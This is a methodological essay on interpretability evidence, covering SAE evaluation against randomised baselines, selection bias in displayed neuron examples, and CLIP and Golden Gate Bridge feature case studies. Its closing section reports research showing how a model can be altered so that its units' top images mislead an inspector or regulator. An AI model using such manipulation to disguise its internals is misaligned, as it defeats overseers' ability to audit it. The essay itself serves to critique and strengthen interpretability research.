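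Commenters on an earlier version of the Pythia study made much the same point in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One looked at the printed examples from random models, found only single-token features, and argued that these are the easiest kind to label. The same commenter described a feature that tracks position in the text and said no random transformer would yield it, but reported no test of this. Another blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse. These replies explain the result well, but the problem remains because researchers still use average scores to show that their dictionaries are good. The analysis of token spread in the revised study brings it close to the critics' view. No one seems to have published a reply to the frozen dictionaries yet.

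The labels from a random network can also be true. The "Stark" feature is active on "Stark" and almost nothing else, so a label naming the token would have high precision and recall. The only mistake would be to infer that the model had learned something about Stark. A label for a trained model's feature may likewise be accurate but describe the input rather than anything the model computes from it.

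To support the stronger inference, a researcher could compare each label with the simplest alternative, a list of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly. If the label predicts activations no better than the list, its score shows only that the SAE can tell tokens apart. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions alongside every new type of SAE, with several runs of each, and comparing the results separately on each measure.

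Whether SAEs find the right features is a separate question, which Korznikov and colleagues tested more directly with artificial data. They mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. They counted a feature as recovered if some stored direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of the three recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

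So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, at least when the features are independent, as they were here. TopK's success shows that this failure isn't inevitable. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that the success carries over to language models, because frozen versions of TopK also did nearly as well as the fully trained one on Gemma. But that argument relies on scores that, according to their own results, can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

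## How examples are chosen for display

Korznikov and colleagues said they chose the sports-team feature from the best of 200. If they hadn't, readers would have had no reason to discount it.

When researchers display examples, they choose which units to show, which of each unit's examples to show, and which wording of the label to keep. Any of these choices can make labels look better than they are, even if every example in the figure is genuine.

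### Choosing examples and wording

Suppose 12 of a unit's 20 strongest examples show dogs and 8 show cars, and a figure has room for five. Five drawn at random would all show dogs about 5 per cent of the time. Someone picking by hand can choose only dogs, and may do so in good faith after deciding that the cars are unrepresentative.

A display that covers a unit's whole activation range can also give the wrong impression of how often each level of activation occurs. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 tokens, with 900 of the activations in the lowest fifth of its range and 10 in the highest. If the display has five examples from each fifth, the highest fifth accounts for 20 per cent of the examples but only 1 per cent of the activations.

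People usually write a label after seeing the examples, so they can adjust the wording until it fits. Suppose that a researcher tries 20 unrelated wordings on a unit that none of them describes, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of passing some test. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

In practice the wordings are often variants of one another, which lowers the figure. But a reader who sees only the final label can't tell how many wordings the researcher tried.

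Reading a label loosely has the same effect as changing its wording. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues describe a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to transit infrastructure such as trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. The feature also responds weakly to mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts, which they give as an example of weak activations that still relate to the label. The connection is easy to see afterwards, but hardly anyone would have predicted it from the label.

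The remedy is to test each new wording on inputs that were not used to come up with it. Templeton and colleagues did this with another feature, using tests that could each have shown their current wording to be wrong. The feature was active on a misspelt variable name in Python code. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose, so "spelling mistakes" was wrong. It was active on division by zero too, so "misspelt code" was too narrow. They settled on "errors in code", then artificially raised the feature's activation while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message.

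### The best of 307,200 units

The choice of units matters most when there are many to choose from. Suppose that a unit without any clear concept has a one in a thousand chance of passing whatever test a researcher uses. That isn't a pessimistic assumption for a test by eye, since annotators sometimes agree on a pattern even in ten random sentences. If none of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had a clear concept, about

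307,200 × 0.001 = 307

would still pass, which is enough for dozens of convincing figures.

The effects of these choices also add up. If the researcher may try ten unrelated wordings on each neuron, the chance that a neuron passes rises to about one in a hundred, and the number of convincing neurons rises to about 3,000. Larger dictionaries offer even more units to choose from. The largest sparse autoencoder in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 33.5 million features, of which about 65 per cent were inactive on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 11.7 million. About 12 of these would pass even a test with a false-pass rate of one in a million.

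A reader therefore needs to know how many units the researchers examined and how many passed. The table gives four invented results from the same test:

| Units examined | Units that passed | Passes expected if no unit has a clear concept | Share of the passes that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 307,200 | 310 | 307 | 99% |
| 307,200 | 3,072 | 307 | 10% |
| 307,200 | 30,720 | 307 | 1% |
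| 100, drawn at random | 5 | 0.1 | 2% |

All four cases could produce the same figure showing five convincing units. In the first case, the figure is no evidence that any unit has a clear concept, while in the last it is good evidence, even though the researchers examined only 100 units. OpenAI gave both numbers for GPT-2 XL when it reported that about one neuron in 300 had a high-scoring explanation.

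The false-pass rate also matters, and it varies greatly between tests. Researchers can estimate it by giving the same test to random directions or an untrained network, as long as they have the same freedom to choose examples and wordings as they had for the real units. Nine photographs can easily share a theme by chance, but a unit is unlikely to respond consistently to one bridge in several languages by chance. A unit that passes a strict enough test can therefore be convincing even if it was selected as the best of millions.

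### The case against argument by example

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make the best-known methodological criticism of such displays in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argue that researchers too often assume, without checking, that a few examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate. Inspecting pictures can lead to cherry-picking, intended or not, and researchers can see in the pictures whatever they already believe, as in a Rorschach test. Inspection also adds "researcher degrees of freedom", which are choices about data and analysis that researchers can make after seeing the results.

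Leavitt and Morcos say a picture of what excites a neuron can also encourage people to assume that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a clearly defined part of the task, and that the neuron is representative of the network. They cite a famous neuron in a language model that seemed to track whether a review was positive or negative. When other researchers removed that neuron, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well, so it didn't depend on the neuron, even though the neuron may well have responded to sentiment.

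Leavitt and Morcos also consider proof of existence a weak result. The prediction that a network contains feature-selective neurons is testable, but finding some explains little unless one knows how many to expect by chance and what else could have produced them. A stronger hypothesis predicts the effect of an intervention. For example, if a network needs neurons that respond to curves, removing them should lower its accuracy on round objects, and removing the more selective ones should lower it more. They recommend that anyone who displays examples include a baseline and show where the examples lie in the distribution they came from.

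The paper itself relies partly on chosen examples. Its two case studies, on single neurons and on heat maps that highlight the important parts of an image, show that attractive displays have misled researchers, but they don't measure how often this happens. Its recommendations would be worth following even if most displays were sound.

A later paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), takes up the criticism and finds some improvement. It judges that intervention-based work more often states hypotheses that evidence could refute, though only weakly to moderately. According to the paper, a properly falsifiable claim needs, among other things, a stable unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for failure. It argues that structural limitations in current intervention-based work still hinder such claims.

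### Emotions and celebrities in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported neurons in CLIP's image network that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its written name. One responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Their overview figure groups such neurons into families, including people, emotions and regions of the world. They selected the neurons from the last convolutional layers of four CLIP models, so any one model may not contain them all. They labelled each neuron by hand after looking at hundreds of inputs that activate it.

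They also claimed that most neurons in this layer are interpretable, which the figure alone can't show. They classified a sample of 50 neurons and judged 76 per cent interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88 per cent. They judged another 18 per cent polysemantic and couldn't interpret the remaining 6 per cent. But the researchers made these judgements themselves, and they compared neurons with random directions only informally.

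Although CLIP models have neurons for some celebrities, Goh and colleagues report that most people the models recognise have no neuron of their own. Donald Trump is the only person for whom they found one in every model. To test that neuron, they collected about 650 images from across its range of activation and sorted them by hand. More than 90 per cent of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. They then searched the web for photographs of various people giving speeches, and found that the neuron responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence than to Trump.

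While sorting the images, they noticed that pictures connected with black and gay rights gave the same neuron strongly negative activations. There were only four such pictures, so they took the top ten web search results for each topic, without looking at the activations first. The new pictures had the same effect. This is a good way to test a category that someone thought of only after seeing the data.

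The evidence for the emotion neurons is more mixed. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* lists phrases that an automatic search found to match each neuron, such as "smile" for the happiness neuron, disclosing in a note that they are "Cherry picked from a set of 28". It also presents emotions as sums of neurons, such as jealousy as "success" plus "grumpy". The researchers removed some neurons from these sums by hand. They then checked every displayed sum by raising the activation of its top neuron while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word increased. This supports the first term of each sum, but it doesn't test the other terms or show how many emotions would give an equally neat result.

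For three neurons, the researchers sorted images from across the full range of activations without seeing how strongly each image activated the neuron. Two, the Trump neuron and one for mental illness, mostly fitted their labels. The third responds to East Africa. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity. Showing only the top images would have hidden this. Three neurons are too few to tell how often this happens.

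Press reports made broader claims. Fortune (2021) wrote that the researchers had found individual neurons to be associated with one particular label or concept, without saying that this applied to only some neurons. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reported that, according to Goh, a majority of CLIP's neurons show evidence of responding to a concept across photographs, sketches and text. The sample of 50 doesn't establish that either, because it covers one layer and counts interpretable neurons whether or not they respond to several kinds of image.

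### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues present the Golden Gate Bridge feature as one of four examples meant only to show that interpretable features exist, and they say that the four are not representative.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also tested its Golden Gate Bridge feature on more than the top examples. It had a language model rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations, and it ran the feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. On each sentence, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is evidence that text about the bridge activates the feature, though one sentence per language is a small test. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to measure systematically whether text about a concept activates the feature labelled with it.

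In another test, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is striking because they had chosen the feature's label from the inputs alone, without checking its effect on the output. But the feature never reaches that level in ordinary use, so the test doesn't show what it does at normal levels.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the label describes only the feature's strongest activations. It argues from the published ratings that the median text activating the feature is "irrelevant" to the bridge. It lists several choices by Templeton and colleagues that make this hard to notice: they named the feature after its top examples, highlighted those examples, amplified the feature to ten times its maximum, and took other examples from evenly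 spaced intervals of activation instead of groups of equal size. The post suggests printing each interval's share of the activations beside its examples, which would take no extra effort.

One commenter proposed weighting each activation by its size, which would probably make the label look better but wouldn't show what the weak activations mean. In another exchange, a participant asked how the researchers had found the features that *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists as relevant to safety, such as one for deception, since the list didn't look like the result of random checking. The question applies to every hand-picked list, because someone who starts from a concept can search millions of features for the one that fits it best.

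Templeton and colleagues used random samples to support their claim about features in general. They compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found that a language model could explain and predict the features significantly better on average. Unlike the bridge example, this comparison is evidence about typical features, but it shows only that they are easier to interpret than neurons.

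### What a chosen example can establish

Researchers can defend displaying chosen units if they claim only that such units exist. Before 2021, one might have doubted that any neuron in an artificial network responds to all three of a person's face, a drawing of them and their written name. A single well-tested neuron is enough to remove that doubt, even if it was hard to find. Leavitt and Morcos allow for this because they call existence a weak result only when there was no strong evidence against it and too little context.

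A unit chosen for display is evidence that such units exist only to the extent that tests support its label. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports language-model neurons that seem to be dedicated to features such as Python code, but cautions that current methods cannot establish this conclusively.

Figures also have to be selective. Studying three CLIP neurons closely required more than 1,500 hand-sorted images, or about 500 per neuron. The relevant layer of the model that Goh and colleagues mainly studied has about 2,560 neurons, so studying all of them this way would require about 1.3 million images. Randomly chosen units would also often do a poor job of explaining what an abstract unit looks like.

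Several groups therefore publish other evidence alongside their chosen examples. *Towards Monosemanticity* combines detailed studies of a few features with human ratings of a large random sample and automatic scores for every feature in the dictionary. OpenAI put top images and synthetic images for every neuron of its main CLIP model in a public browser. A reader can estimate how common a kind of unit is by opening units in the browser at random. If none of 50 random units is as clear as those in the figure, the reader can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of all units are that clear.

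Without a random sample, a chosen example doesn't support any claim about how common units of its kind are. Even a good random sample doesn't show that anyone understands the model as a whole. OpenAI noticed that CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but could find no San Francisco neuron. The information must be somewhere in the activations, so a complete list of accurate neuron labels would still leave out something the model can do. Anthropic presented the Claude 3 Sonnet features to the public as a first detailed look inside a modern production model, but states in its paper that the set of features is incomplete and that there is no rigorous way yet to check whether they faithfully capture the model's computations.

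### Altered models

The researchers who made the displays described so far wanted to find out what their units do, but a developer might want a model's units to look harmless to a regulator. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024) showed that someone can alter an image classifier so that its units' top images change while its accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point, and they report similar findings for several network designs.

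The units' responses to other images changed as well, so the new top images may describe the altered units correctly. But two models can evidently give nearly the same answers even though their units have very different top images. Top images alone are therefore weak evidence of how a model reaches its answers, and Nanfack and colleagues urge caution in using them that way. Their result matters most to an inspector who has to rely on a model's supplier. Before trusting the labels, the inspector would need to test the units on other data and measure their effect on the output. The result doesn't suggest that ordinary training disguises units by accident.
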